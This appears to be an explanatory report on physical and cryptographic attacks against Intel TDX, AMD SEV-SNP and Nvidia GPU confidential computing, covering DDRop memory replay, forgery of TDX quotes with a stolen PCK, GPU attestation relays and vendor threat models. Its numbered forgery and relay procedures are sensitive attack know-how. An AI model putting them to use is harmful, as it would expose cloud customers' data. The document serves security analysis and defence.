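Intel responded to Battering RAM partly by pointing to cryptographic integrity, a stronger form of memory protection on some newer Xeon processors. TDX can use either this or logical integrity, which is the default.

In logical-integrity mode, each line of memory has one extra bit that records whether a TDX virtual machine or other software wrote it. According to Intel's technical paper on memory protection, other software gets a fixed pattern when it tries to read a line that belongs to TDX. When a TDX virtual machine reads a line that other software has overwritten, the processor reports an error. But the bit is the same for every TDX virtual machine, so if one overwrites another's memory, the victim reads noise without the processor reporting an error.

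Cryptographic-integrity mode adds a 28-bit MAC to each line. An attacker has about a one in 268 million chance of guessing a MAC correctly, and a wrong guess can shut TDX down if TDX's own firmware reads the damaged line. The MAC uses bits reserved for error correction, so it takes no extra memory or bandwidth. But this leaves fewer bits for correcting errors, which gives cloud providers a reason to stay with the default mode.

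The MAC depends on the ciphertext, some status bits, secret keys and a value derived from the address, but not on a counter. If a virtual machine writes to the same address twice, the first ciphertext and its MAC remain a valid pair, so the processor cannot tell that they are out of date.

A 2022 Intel white paper lists "Cross Domain Replay Attacks" among the threats that the company's multi-key memory encryption mitigates. These are replays between memory areas with different keys. The claim is sound because data recorded under one key decrypts to noise under another, but it does not cover replays under a single key. Intel stated in the first version of its technical paper, in November 2025, that neither mode protects against replay by a physical attacker.

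The Battering RAM researchers still expected cryptographic integrity to withstand simple redirection. Their interposer could replay a line's ciphertext but not the MAC in the error-correction bits. In 2025, replaying both seemed to require a more capable device that would be much harder to build.

### DDRop

DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, replays old data and its MAC by preventing a write from taking effect. De Meulemeester and colleagues, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, built a DDR5 interposer that makes a memory module reject a write command and hides the rejection from the processor. The module keeps the old data and MAC, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

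Battering RAM's redirection is impractical on DDR5 because of how DDR5 encodes addresses on the bus, but DDRop does not need to alter addresses. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes DDRop as the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding assembly labour and research. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, the device is small and lets the memory run at full speed, so a slow memory bus no longer reveals the attack. Installing it takes a few minutes of physical access to the server. After that, the attacker works entirely through software, but needs control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, which a server's owner has.

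Johnson and colleagues had anticipated an attack with this effect in 2021. Among the software attacks that the old tree protected against, they listed one that changes a module's settings so that writes do not last. Another forerunner, *CacheWarp*, worked against SEV-SNP without added hardware. The attacker interrupted a CVM and made the processor discard recent changes in its cache before they reached memory, so the CVM continued with the old values.

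An interposer that drops a write can only preserve what is already in memory, so the attacker needs useful old data to be there beforehand. A hypervisor can often arrange this without relying on a bug in the victim's software, because it decides which parts of memory a virtual machine uses and when to move its data elsewhere.

The public results for AMD are less specific than those for Intel. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines under SEV-SNP, which could, for example, leave a virtual machine using an outdated password list or balance. They claim a forged measurement only for TDX. The Hacker News reports in its headline that both products are broken, but the detailed demonstrations it describes are on TDX. The replayed measurements on SEV-SNP come from two earlier attacks, BadRAM and Battering RAM.

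### From a missing write to control of memory

On TDX, the researchers attacked page tables, which translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical memory addresses. A hypervisor that controlled these tables could secretly swap a virtual machine's pages, so Intel gives control of the tables to the TDX module, which is trusted firmware. The module encrypts each virtual machine's tables with that machine's own key.

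The attack begins with a virtual machine that belongs to the attacker. The attacker prepares an area of memory so that its ciphertext decrypts under this machine's key to a set of page-table entries. The hypervisor then gives the area to the TDX module for a new page table. The module fills it with empty entries, but the interposer drops those writes, so the new table contains the attacker's entries. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

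With these entries, the attacker's virtual machine can read from and write to any physical address. It still can't recover another virtual machine's data, because the processor uses the attacker's key to decrypt it. Data that the attacker writes to the victim's memory also turns into noise when the victim reads it, because the victim's key is different. In logical-integrity mode, however, the attacker can still use that noise.

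TDX has a debugging mode that lets the hypervisor read a virtual machine's memory in plaintext. A flag in the machine's control data controls this mode, and customers check that debugging is off before they send any secrets. The attacker overwrites the part of the control data that holds the flag. The new contents decrypt to effectively random bits, so each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debugging on.

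If each attempt independently has a one-half chance of success, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1/2)^n. The attacker needs two attempts on average, and seven are enough in more than 99% of cases. Once the flag is on, the hypervisor copies the victim's memory through the official debugging interface. The attacker then restores the original control data, and the victim keeps running with its attestation status unchanged.

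An attacker can restore the victim's original ciphertext without the victim's key. When the attacker's virtual machine reads the ciphertext, the processor decrypts it with the attacker's key, which produces a meaningless string. If the virtual machine later writes that string back to the same address, the processor encrypts it with the same key and recreates the victim's ciphertext.

### A false measurement with a genuine signature

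In the researchers' other demonstration, the attacker starts their own virtual machine instead of targeting a victim's. It can contain any software they like, such as a customer's program with an added back door. The TDX module measures this software correctly and stores the measurement in the machine's control data, which it encrypts with that machine's key. The page-table attack gives the attacker access to this data under the same key, so there is no noise. The attacker then replaces the measurement with that of the customer's genuine program.

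When the virtual machine requests a report, the TDX module copies in the false measurement and returns a report that is valid in every other respect. A remote customer who checks it would conclude that the genuine program is running. As in the Battering RAM attack on SEV-SNP, the measurement is vulnerable between measuring and signing because it sits in memory without freshness checks, and the signature only protects it from changes made after signing.

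Client SGX's tree guards against the reverse of this forgery, in which the attacker keeps the measurement but swaps the software. Without replay protection, an attacker could load a legitimate enclave, let the processor measure it, and then replace its contents with a recorded copy of another enclave's.

### What cryptographic integrity still prevents

Cryptographic integrity stops the attack on the debug flag. The MAC depends on the key, so when the attacker's virtual machine overwrites another's control data, the MAC check fails the next time the TDX module reads that data. Cryptographic integrity doesn't stop the forgery, because the attacker uses only their own virtual machine's key. The old page-table entries still have the MAC that the processor computed for them, and the false measurement gets a correct MAC when the attacker writes it.

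| Result of DDRop on TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt another virtual machine's memory or control data | Yes | No |
| Switch on a victim's debugging mode and read its memory | Yes | No |
| Forge the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Yes | Yes |

Intel's advice after Battering RAM, to use the cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection against attacks that use aliases, was therefore only partly right. The mode makes it harder for one virtual machine to tamper with another, and a customer whose data is already inside a genuine virtual machine is better off with it. But it doesn't help a customer who is still deciding, based on an attestation, where to send the data.

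A provider can also put existing customers in that position by shutting down their virtual machines, which it can do at any time. The customer then has to check the replacement's attestation before sending the secrets again. If the replacement is the attacker's, the customer hands over the data that cryptographic integrity had protected in the original. This takes longer than switching on a debug flag, and an unexplained restart might make a careful customer suspicious, but nothing in the attestation would reveal the attack.

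Unlike forgery with a stolen attestation key, this forgery requires the attacker to produce each false report on a real TDX machine with the interposer installed.

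## What a stolen attestation key can forge

An attacker who holds the right signing key can forge attestations on any computer, without an interposer or a protected machine. The key's place in Intel's chain of signatures determines which false claims the attacker can make. WireTap and TEE.fail took keys from different places in that chain.

### Intel's chain, link by link

The chain starts with Intel's root key, whose certificate is valid until the end of 2049. Intel's certificate specification (2020) describes two intermediate keys under the root, one for single-processor machines and one for multiprocessor servers. They sign a certificate for each machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), and that certificate is valid for about seven years. The certificate contains the public half of the PCK, an identifier for the processor or server, and the version numbers of its security-critical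 components. A security update that raises these numbers gives the machine a new PCK, which needs its own certificate.

The private half of the PCK stays on the machine. The processor derives it from secrets in its fuses and releases it only to the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), an SGX enclave that Intel wrote and signed. The PCE certifies another Intel enclave, the quoting enclave, which signs the quotes that customers see.

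On a TDX machine, the quoting enclave generates an attestation key and puts a hash of the public half into a report about itself (Intel, 2023). The processor adds a MAC that only the PCE on the same machine can check. If the MAC is correct, the quoting enclave is running on that machine, and the PCE signs the report with the PCK. Every later quote includes this signed report and the PCK certificate.

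| Key | Holder of the secret half | What the key signs |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Intel | The intermediate keys |
| Intermediate key | Intel | Each machine's PCK, with its identifier and version numbers |
| PCK | The PCE on that machine | The quoting enclave's measurement and a hash of its public key |
| Attestation key | The quoting enclave on that machine | The measurement of the customer's software and any data the software adds |

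A remote verifier follows these signatures from the quote back to Intel's root. It cannot repeat the MAC check, which works only on the machine itself, so it takes the PCK's signature as proof that the PCE carried out the check.

TDX uses the same chain as SGX. A TDX virtual machine can't run SGX enclaves, so the host runs the signing enclaves outside it. SGX and TDX have separate quoting enclaves, but the same PCE certifies both with the same kind of key (Intel, 2024). An attacker who obtains a machine's PCK can therefore forge both SGX and TDX quotes.

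### What each key can sign

WireTap extracted the attestation key from the SGX quoting enclave. An attacker with this key can sign a quote for any enclave, real or invented. The quote also needs the PCK's signature on the attestation key, but the attacker can copy that from any genuine quote the machine has produced.

A key stolen this way should not work for TDX quotes, because the verifier also checks which enclave the PCK certified, and the SGX quoting enclave has a different measurement from the TDX one. The key survives a restart. According to Intel (2025), the SGX quoting enclave derives the same key from the processor's secrets each time, until an update changes one of the version numbers.

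TEE.fail took the PCK, one level up. Chuang and colleagues used it to certify attestation keys that they had made themselves, outside any Intel enclave. To forge a TDX quote, an attacker with a stolen PCK would proceed as follows:

1. Generate a new attestation key on an ordinary computer.
2. Write a report that contains the measurement of Intel's genuine TDX quoting enclave and a hash of the new public key, and sign it with the stolen PCK.
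3. Write the body of the quote, with the measurement that the customer expects, debugging marked as off, and the customer's random number.
4. Sign the body with the new attestation key and attach the machine's genuine PCK certificate.

The attacker can repeat this with as many attestation keys as they like, so blocking one of them doesn't help a verifier. Neither theft lets the attacker change what Intel signed, so a forged quote still has to carry the stolen key's certificate, with that processor's identifier and version numbers.

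### A quote with an impossible measurement

TEE.fail demonstrated this with a forged TDX quote whose measurements were nonsense values (0x1337…). Intel's verification library accepted the quote and gave it the highest status, UpToDate.

A TDX measurement is a 384-bit hash. Finding software that produces a chosen 384-bit value would take around 2^384 attempts, so no real virtual machine could have had these measurements, and the quote must be a forgery.

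The library was working as Intel designed and documented it. It checks the certificates, revocation lists, signatures, version numbers and the identity of the quoting enclave. The customer has to check the measurement of the virtual machine, since only the customer knows which software should be running. The UpToDate status therefore covers the machine's security updates but not the customer's software.

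A customer who compares measurements would have rejected the 0x1337 quote, but an attacker can just as easily write in the correct measurement. The expected value is often public, especially for open networks, where anyone must be able to check the software.

### Why the verifier cannot tell

A digital signature depends only on the key and the message, so a signature an attacker makes with the real PCK has the same mathematical properties as one made inside the PCE. Analyzing the signature cannot show where it was computed.

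The other usual checks don't help. The attacker is writing a new quote, so they can include the verifier's random number and the hash of their own public key. The customer then has a secure connection to a machine that the attacker can read.

Intel also offers a version of its quote verification library that runs inside an enclave on the verifier's side. The enclave protects the result of the check from tampering, but a quote forged with a stolen attestation key still passes because its signature is valid.

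### One processor, any number of statements

Suppose an attacker extracts one PCK and then rents 1,000 ordinary computers with no TEE. Each can present a valid quote for any software, and the attacker never needs to touch the original server again. The key is a short string of data, so the attacker could also sell copies.

However, all 1,000 quotes would contain the same processor identifier. Anyone who collected them would see that they all appear to come from one processor, and a system that lets each processor register only once would accept just one. To pose as 1,000 processors, the attacker would need a key from each of 1,000 genuine processors. Separate customers who don't compare their quotes would not see the repetition, and even one who saw several quotes with the same identifier might not be suspicious, since a single server normally hosts many virtual machines.

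The theft also doesn't expose data on other people's servers. If a hospital's virtual machine runs on an honest provider's hardware, a key stolen from a server elsewhere doesn't expose the hospital's data. The theft endangers customers who would send secrets to any machine with a valid Intel quote. Customers who accept only particular processors are safe as long as the stolen key did not come from one of them.

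### What revocation requires

Intel can revoke a PCK certificate by adding it to a published revocation list, and a quote that depends on a revoked certificate fails verification. Revocation would stop forgeries made with the PCK or with an attestation key that the PCK certified.

But Intel first has to learn that a key has leaked, and which one. Once somebody identifies a forged quote, Intel can easily tell which key leaked, because the quote includes the certificate. The 0x1337 quote would have been enough to justify a revocation, since no genuine machine could have produced it. A forger trying to avoid detection would use a plausible measurement, so Intel would need other evidence, such as leaked secrets or one processor identifier appearing at two distant sites at once.

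*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), a proposal for certifying which organisation manages a machine, adds that the vendor may take time to act on a report. Verifiers must then fetch the new revocation list. Intel's library reports an out-of-date list in a separate field, but the verification call doesn't return an error just because the list has expired. A careless verifier could keep using an old copy and go on accepting a revoked key.

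Security updates offer a second, weaker remedy. When Intel requires a new update, quotes made with an older PCK lose their UpToDate status. Strict verifiers then reject them, although Intel lets customers accept outdated machines under their own rules, for example to give operators time to update. An attacker who still has the server can also install the update and extract the new PCK in the same way, because no update changes the memory encryption. Revoking every processor with this weakness would stop the forgeries but also shut out honest operators of the same hardware.

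### AMD's attestation key

The key that TEE.fail stole from the AMD server belonged to an application, so TEE.fail did not forge an AMD report. AMD's on-chip Secure Processor uses the AMD attestation key, but on Intel machines, as Sakurai points out, the attestation key is in main memory, where an interposer can observe its use.

An attacker who steals an application's key can still undermine a genuine attestation. For example, an AMD report may contain the hash of the public key for an encrypted connection. An attacker who has extracted the matching secret key from the CVM can impersonate the CVM on that connection, even though the report is genuine. Sakurai describes such leaks as one way to make a relay attack work, in which an attacker answers a challenge with an attestation from a different machine. The damage is limited to the program that lost its key, whereas an attacker with a stolen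 PCK can forge attestations for any program.

### The networks that researchers tested

Most of the systems the researchers tested were blockchain networks. Many of these had admitted strangers' machines if they presented a valid quote, so a forged quote was very valuable to an attacker. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, lists the targets and their responses.

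BuilderNet assembles transactions into blocks for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars each month. It uses TDX so that the operators of its machines cannot see pending transactions. An operator who could see them might place their own trade just ahead of a large order and profit from the price change, which is called frontrunning. Chuang and colleagues showed how a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and then frontrun without detection. According to the survey, they did this on a non-production instance.

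Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the network was not affected because operators needed permission to join and had to use approved clouds, where they would have no physical access to the servers. This argument is incomplete because a key extracted from a server elsewhere can sign a quote for a machine supposedly in an approved cloud, so the attacker doesn't need access to the cloud's hardware. BuilderNet's real protection was its control over who could join and from which network addresses. Flashbots also said that forging Microsoft Azure's additional attestations, as the researchers had discussed, would not be enough to get around BuilderNet.

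WireTap targeted **Phala**'s SGX-based network, and TEE.fail targeted dstack, Phala's toolkit for running ordinary packaged applications in TDX virtual machines. Because dstack handles attestation for the applications built on it, Chuang and colleagues concluded that all of them lost TDX's guarantees. They demonstrated this with a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, in tests that also involved a GPU's attestation. Phala has since joined Proof of Cloud, a project in which witnesses confirm which provider controls a given machine.

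**Crust** is a storage network that pays participants to store files and relies on SGX to check that they do. It was one of four networks in the WireTap tests, with Phala, Secret Network and IntegriTEE. Crust depends on the enclave more for honest accounting than for secrecy. A participant who can forge quotes can replace the enclave with a program that falsely reports storing files. The survey describes the responses of the directly attacked networks only as a group. They moved to other arrangements or added lists of approved machines.

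Secret Network suffered the most serious compromise, because all its validators share one master key. The researchers obtained that key in two ways. In the WireTap tests, they used a forged quote to join Secret's test network, which then sent them the seed from which its keys derive. In the TEE.fail attack, they stole a private key from a Secret enclave, bypassing attestation altogether.

An attacker who has the master key no longer needs to pass a check, so revoking a PCK would not repair the damage. The network would have to replace the master key. Anyone with the old key could still read data already encrypted under it if they had kept a copy, and anyone can copy data from a public blockchain.

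Secret now admits machines hosted on Azure without individual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are. Other machines must be on an approved list or be admitted by a network vote. In practice, Secret has gone back to trusting a cloud operator, which SGX was supposed to make unnecessary.

The forged TDX quote also passed the checks of **Automata**, whose software verifies Intel quotes inside blockchain contracts. The researchers used a test network, but Automata's verifier runs on 11 live networks, and many other projects rely on it. Several of those projects add restrictions, such as approved lists of software or network addresses. Restrictions on who may connect are more useful than a list of approved software, which a careful forger could get past by copying a measurement from it.

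The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary parties as trusted nodes, and the networks seem to have agreed. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already had further controls on its operators or added them, and none said it would stay open to anyone with a valid quote.

The TEE.fail researchers knew of no use of their attack outside their own tests when they announced it in October 2025. Neither the survey nor Sakurai's paper of September 2026 reports any. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a competent forgery would pass verification like a genuine quote and the victim would have nothing to report.

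## Whether a GPU's attestation is tied to the machine that presents it

The applications in the dstack tests requested attestations from both Intel's TDX and an Nvidia GPU. Chuang and colleagues could forge the Intel attestation, but they had no Nvidia key, so they instead presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer. The applications accepted it because nothing in a GPU's attestation tied it to a particular machine.

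### Nvidia's chain of certificates

Nvidia publishes few details about how its GPU attestation works. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the process on an H100 by intercepting calls between Nvidia's software and the GPU.

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on the chip. Only a small security processor inside the GPU can use it. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with hashes of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so different firmware gives a different key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key. The rest of the chain consists of four certificates, for the device, the provisioner, the GPU model and Nvidia's root key.

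The program that checks all this normally runs inside the CVM. It gets two of the certificates from the GPU and three from the driver, but replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver. It verifies the signatures and checks Nvidia's online service for revoked certificates. Then it requests a report containing a new random number.

The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or a setting. The program compares them with reference values that Nvidia signs and publishes for each version of the driver and firmware. A hospital can rebuild its own software and compute the expected measurement, but for the GPU it has to accept Nvidia's values. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) studied TDX machines with H100s on Google Cloud, and its main findings include firmware that outsiders cannot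 verify.

Nvidia also offers a remote service that runs the checks for the customer. Intel's competing service, Trust Authority, can check GPU reports locally but still fetches the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia.

Nvidia handles revocation more strictly than Intel's library does. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the result of a GPU check records whether the revocation service's reply contained the random number from the request. A verifier that reads this field will detect a replayed reply.

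### The encrypted channel and the GPU's memory

The GPU and the driver inside the CVM agree on a shared secret using a standard protocol, SPDM. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it, 32 for copying data and the others for commands, error messages and erasing memory. The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory, so the driver encrypts data and places it in a shared buffer. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

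Each data-copying channel has a counter that increases with every message, so the GPU rejects an old ciphertext if an attacker resends it. The connection between processor and GPU therefore has the freshness protection that the server's main memory lacks. However, Gu and colleagues found that some information about commands crosses the connection unencrypted, although the contents of the commands stay encrypted. An attacker who controls the host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by altering this information.

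A more serious weakness is that the CVM holds its copy of the channel's keys in main memory. An attacker who can read a CVM's memory, as DDRop allows in TDX's default mode, could find the keys there and decrypt the traffic without touching the GPU.

Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential applications on clusters of servers, says Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts it. Gu and colleagues, who studied the GPU much more closely, say the data there is plaintext, protected by the sealed package and by a firewall that blocks the host. They tested the firewall by reading the GPU's entire 16-megabyte range of control registers from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and Nvidia has not published what most of those registers do.

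### From Hopper to Blackwell and later systems

Large models need several GPUs, but Nvidia's first confidential computing software for Hopper allowed only one per CVM. A later mode, Protected PCIe, supports several. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic between GPUs, which uses a faster connection called NVLink. Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper for speed. An attacker who can tap NVLink or its switches might therefore see data in plaintext, although Gu and colleagues did not try this.

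Blackwell GPUs also encrypt NVLink, but according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a verifier still checks a TDX quote and a GPU report. Encrypting the links does not prove that the quote and the report come from the same machine.

A planned feature called Trusted I/O is more relevant to this problem. It would let the GPU access the CVM's private memory directly instead of through the shared buffer. Trusted firmware on the processor's side would first check the GPU's identity and firmware, then pass the evidence to the CVM for a final decision. Intel and AMD have each published a version of the technology. But according to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's release notes for driver 590 show that Hopper and Blackwell both still use the shared buffer. Linux had no support for the PCIe part until version 6.19, in February 2026.

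Nvidia is also extending attestation to the equipment between GPUs. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the switch chip for sixth-generation NVLink and several network cards. In a rack-scale system, a verifier can then check the switches' firmware as well as the GPUs'. But each attestation report describes a single device, so a full set of valid reports doesn't prove that the devices are wired together.

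### A relayed report

Binding a GPU's attestation to a machine would mean cryptographically linking the GPU's report to the CVM or processor that uses the GPU. Goodin reports that Nvidia's GPUs had no such link when the researchers announced TEE.fail. The GPU's report contained no identifier for the CVM or the processor. According to Intel's documentation, the design relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU, and *C8s* likewise calls the CPU the trust anchor.

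This arrangement works on an honest machine. The hospital checks the CVM's measurement to confirm that the CVM contains a genuine Nvidia driver and a program that checks the GPU. That software accepts only a genuine GPU and encrypts the data for it. The hospital learns from the CVM's software which GPU is attached, and it trusts that software because of the CPU's signature.

Suppose the hospital wants a language model to summarise patient records. The provider has stolen a PCK from an Intel server and also rents a machine with an H100 in confidential mode from a reputable cloud.

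1. The hospital sends a random number and asks for both attestations.
2. The provider forges a TDX quote with the measurement the hospital expects, the random number and a hash of the provider's own public key.
3. The provider passes the random number to the rented H100, which signs a genuine report containing it.
4. The hospital checks both documents. The signatures lead to Intel's and Nvidia's root keys, and both documents contain the right random number.
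5. The hospital sends the records over an encrypted connection that ends at the provider's ordinary server, where the model runs in the clear.

This is a relay attack. The random number proves that the GPU's report is new, but the rented H100 will sign any number its user supplies. The H100 never receives the patient records. The researchers pointed out that an attacker who relays a report this way does not need to own a GPU.

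Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on the dstack notebook host, where programmers write and run code in a browser, and on the language-model chat interface. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE. A chat user could have checked the evidence, found it valid and typed messages the operator could read.

Phala's current instructions for its GPU service show how easily a user can rely on the machine under test. Before checking the attestation, users open a terminal in their notebook and confirm that it reports confidential mode as on and TDX as present. This catches accidental misconfiguration, but an operator with a forged quote also controls the terminal and can make it print the expected output.

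A genuine GPU in confidential mode had produced the borrowed report, so the report was accurate. The researchers did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU, decrypt its traffic or alter its firmware. The attack does not expose a customer whose data reaches a genuine CVM with a genuine GPU. Goodin's attribution of the weakness in all three vendors' products to deterministic memory encryption is misleading for Nvidia, because the attack needed deterministic encryption only to steal Intel's key. An H100 does not rely on memory encryption, and its ciphertexts on the encrypted channel do not repeat.

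### What the verifier can still conclude

A verifier might want to confirm that a genuine GPU exists, that it is in the machine at the other end of the connection, or that it ran a particular workload. Stealing a CPU's key affects these claims differently.

| Claim | Basis for it on an honest machine | With a stolen Intel PCK |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine GPU with approved firmware exists | The GPU's signature | Still holds |
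| The GPU is in this machine | The CVM's software, which the CPU's quote identifies | No longer reliable |
| The GPU ran this workload | The CVM's software, which the CPU's quote identifies | No longer reliable |

Even the claim that a genuine GPU exists is weaker than it may seem, because one rented GPU can supply reports for any number of fake servers. But those reports would all carry the same device certificate. Customers on one server normally share a processor identifier, whereas a GPU's certificate should reach only one customer at a time. This holds at least for the system that CENSUS tested in 2025, where Nvidia's feature for dividing one GPU among several users was unavailable in confidential mode. Two unrelated customers who received the same GPU's certificate at the same moment would therefore have good evidence of a relay, but they would have to compare certificates to discover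 it.

A GPU measures its firmware and configuration but not the model or code it runs, so its report gives no direct evidence about the workload. *PAL*M*, a design for attesting properties of AI models, therefore uses the GPU's attestation only to check the GPU's configuration, and the CVM has to fetch that attestation. CENSUS also found that software must switch the GPU to a "ready" state before it accepts work, and that the report does not include this state.

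### Connections diverted to another machine

A similar problem can arise between the customer and the CVM. The customer's data usually travels over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, in which a server presents a certificate for its name and proves that it holds the matching key. Attested TLS adds evidence that the server runs in a TEE. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid identity and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

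Intel's version, RA-TLS, and a draft internet standard replace the ordinary certificate with attestation evidence. The client then learns what software is running on the server, but not whose server it is. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found through formal analysis that an attacker can divert such a connection to another server. If two machines run the same software, the client can't tell them apart. Sardar (2026) describes the core problem as binding evidence to an unauthenticated server.

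A diverted connection still ends in a TEE with the expected software. Sakurai therefore argues that diversion is a threat only if the attacker can physically attack the new machine. This may understate the threat, since a customer could have legal reasons to keep data with one provider. But Sakurai's argument does explain why cheap interposers make diversion more dangerous, because an attacker can redirect a connection from a guarded data centre to a server with an interposer under one of its memory modules.

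In a follow-up paper, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying the evidence to a connection while it is being set up. These use random numbers from the client, the server's public key, a value derived from the start of the connection, and combinations of these. Using ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a model of a protocol, they found that none of the seven prevents a relay, in which the client accepts evidence from one machine while its connection ends at another.

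The attack assumes the attacker has obtained the secret key the genuine CVM uses to set up connections. The seven methods fail because none includes a secret that only the client and the CVM share. The researchers therefore recommend attesting after the connection is set up, when such a secret exists.

Several vendors have acknowledged the flaw, CVE-2026-33697, which has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. One of them, Privasys, moved to attestation after set-up in September 2026. Sardar and colleagues consider Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system still vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which handles AI features for WhatsApp. Sardar said in a talk that shares the earlier paper's title, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, that an extensive review by the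 security company Trail of Bits had missed the attack.

Sardar and colleagues say that these attacks require a leaked key but not physical access. Sakurai agrees that a key must leak, but argues that it can leak only through a physical attack, at least in designs that include the server's certificate in the evidence. He reaches this conclusion by not considering faulty software, whereas Sardar and colleagues include both faulty software and keys that an attacker can guess. They cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while signalling success, but they do not show that it exposed a key in any attested TLS product. Their broader assumption still seems more realistic, because a customer cannot rule out bugs in the software that generates the keys.

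The relay against a GPU is easier, because the attacker needs no secret from the GPU or from the CVM it is attached to.

### Would binding be enough?

One way to bind a GPU to a machine is to put the GPU's report inside the CPU's quote. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the CVM collects the GPU's report and places it, with details of the machine, in the part of the TDX quote that the CVM may fill in. That part holds only 64 bytes, too few for the report's 64 records, so it would have to contain a hash of the report.

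This design makes it harder for a hardware provider to replay an old attestation or move the CVM to another machine, but it depends entirely on the CPU's signature. An attacker with a stolen PCK can obtain a report from a rented GPU and put the report's hash in a forged quote, so that the two documents match.

Binding in the other direction would put something about the CVM into the report that the GPU signs. This doesn't help either if the GPU just copies in a value from the software that requests the report, because the attacker controls the software on the rented machine and can supply the public key from the forged quote.

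A stronger version would have the GPU verify the processor it is connected to and include that processor's identity in its report. This would stop the relay described above, because a rented GPU's report would identify the cloud's processor, and the customer would see that it differs from the one in the forged quote. But an attacker who owned a GPU might be able to connect it to a computer that uses the stolen key to impersonate the processor it came from. If the GPU accepted that key as proof of the processor's identity, it would set up its encrypted channel with the attacker's software.

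Binding would also not protect against DDRop's false measurements. Even if the GPU were genuine, in the same machine and correctly bound to the attacker's CVM, the back door in that CVM would still have access to everything the CVM sent to the GPU.

Attesting after a TLS connection is set up has the same limit. It stops a relay because the attacker in the middle does not know the secret shared by the client and the genuine CVM. But an attacker with a stolen PCK does not need a genuine CVM. The client connects directly to the attacker, who knows the connection's secret and can put the right value into a forged quote.

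In Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for the processor's identifier, and the customer compares this with the identifier in the quote. The customer therefore rejects a quote forged with a stolen key unless the key came from one of the organisation's own chips. TEE Anchor covers processors from Intel, AMD and Arm but not GPUs, so the customer would still depend on the CVM's software to learn which GPU is attached.

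## Why chip vendors exclude physical attackers from their threat models

Binding and lists of approved machines limit the damage from a weakness that Intel and AMD do not plan to fix in their current processors. Both companies responded similarly to Battering RAM and TEE.fail, saying that the attacker needs physical access to the server and that such attacks are out of scope.

### What "out of scope" means

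If a vendor claims that a product is secure against an attack and the attack succeeds, the product has a defect and customers can expect a fix. A vendor makes no such claim about an out-of-scope attack, so it has promised no fix even if the attack works every time. In its bulletin on Battering RAM, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD describes a method that could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of CVMs, but says it plans no mitigations because the attack falls outside its published threat model.

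"Vulnerable but unlikely to be attacked" is a forecast about attackers. It depends on equipment prices and who wants the data, so it can become false even if the product doesn't change. In its 2020 white paper, AMD mixed this forecast with a statement of scope. It added that the bus attacks it excluded were very complex and required considerable local access and resources. That was a fair description in 2020, when the best-known published attack had used a professional analyser. It is much less convincing now that the parts for an interposer cost $50 or $159. AMD's two 2025 bulletins cite the white paper's table of threats but do not repeat the remark about difficulty.

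Vendors can exclude software attacks too. TDXRay is a set of techniques that a malicious host can use to trace the memory accesses of a TDX virtual machine. In its *TDXRay* bulletin, AMD classifies all of them as "known, documented, and out-of-scope behaviors" of its own product.

A vendor can still add defenses against attacks it excludes from its threat model. Asad and colleagues call AMD's exclusion of physical attacks architectural rather than a gap that a later version will close, but they also write that AMD has begun to narrow the exclusion with the start-up check for memory aliases. The attestation report now shows whether that check has completed. Including an attack in the threat model does not guarantee protection against it, and AMD's white paper opens with a notice that readers should treat every protection it describes as a goal.

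### What each vendor excludes

Both Intel and AMD still claim to protect against simple physical attacks. The standard example is the cold boot attack, in which an attacker restarts the machine or removes a memory module and reads the data that remains in the chips for a short time after they lose power. The attacker gets only a single copy of the ciphertext, which reveals little when the encryption is deterministic. Intel writes in its technical paper on memory protection that its encryption works best in this situation.

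| Physical attack | Intel SGX and TDX on servers | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Read a module after a reset or removal | Covered | Covered |
| Record the bus of a running machine | Not covered once the attacker sees data change | Out of scope according to AMD's 2025 bulletin |
| Corrupt data on the bus | Not covered by default, partly covered with cryptographic integrity | Out of scope |
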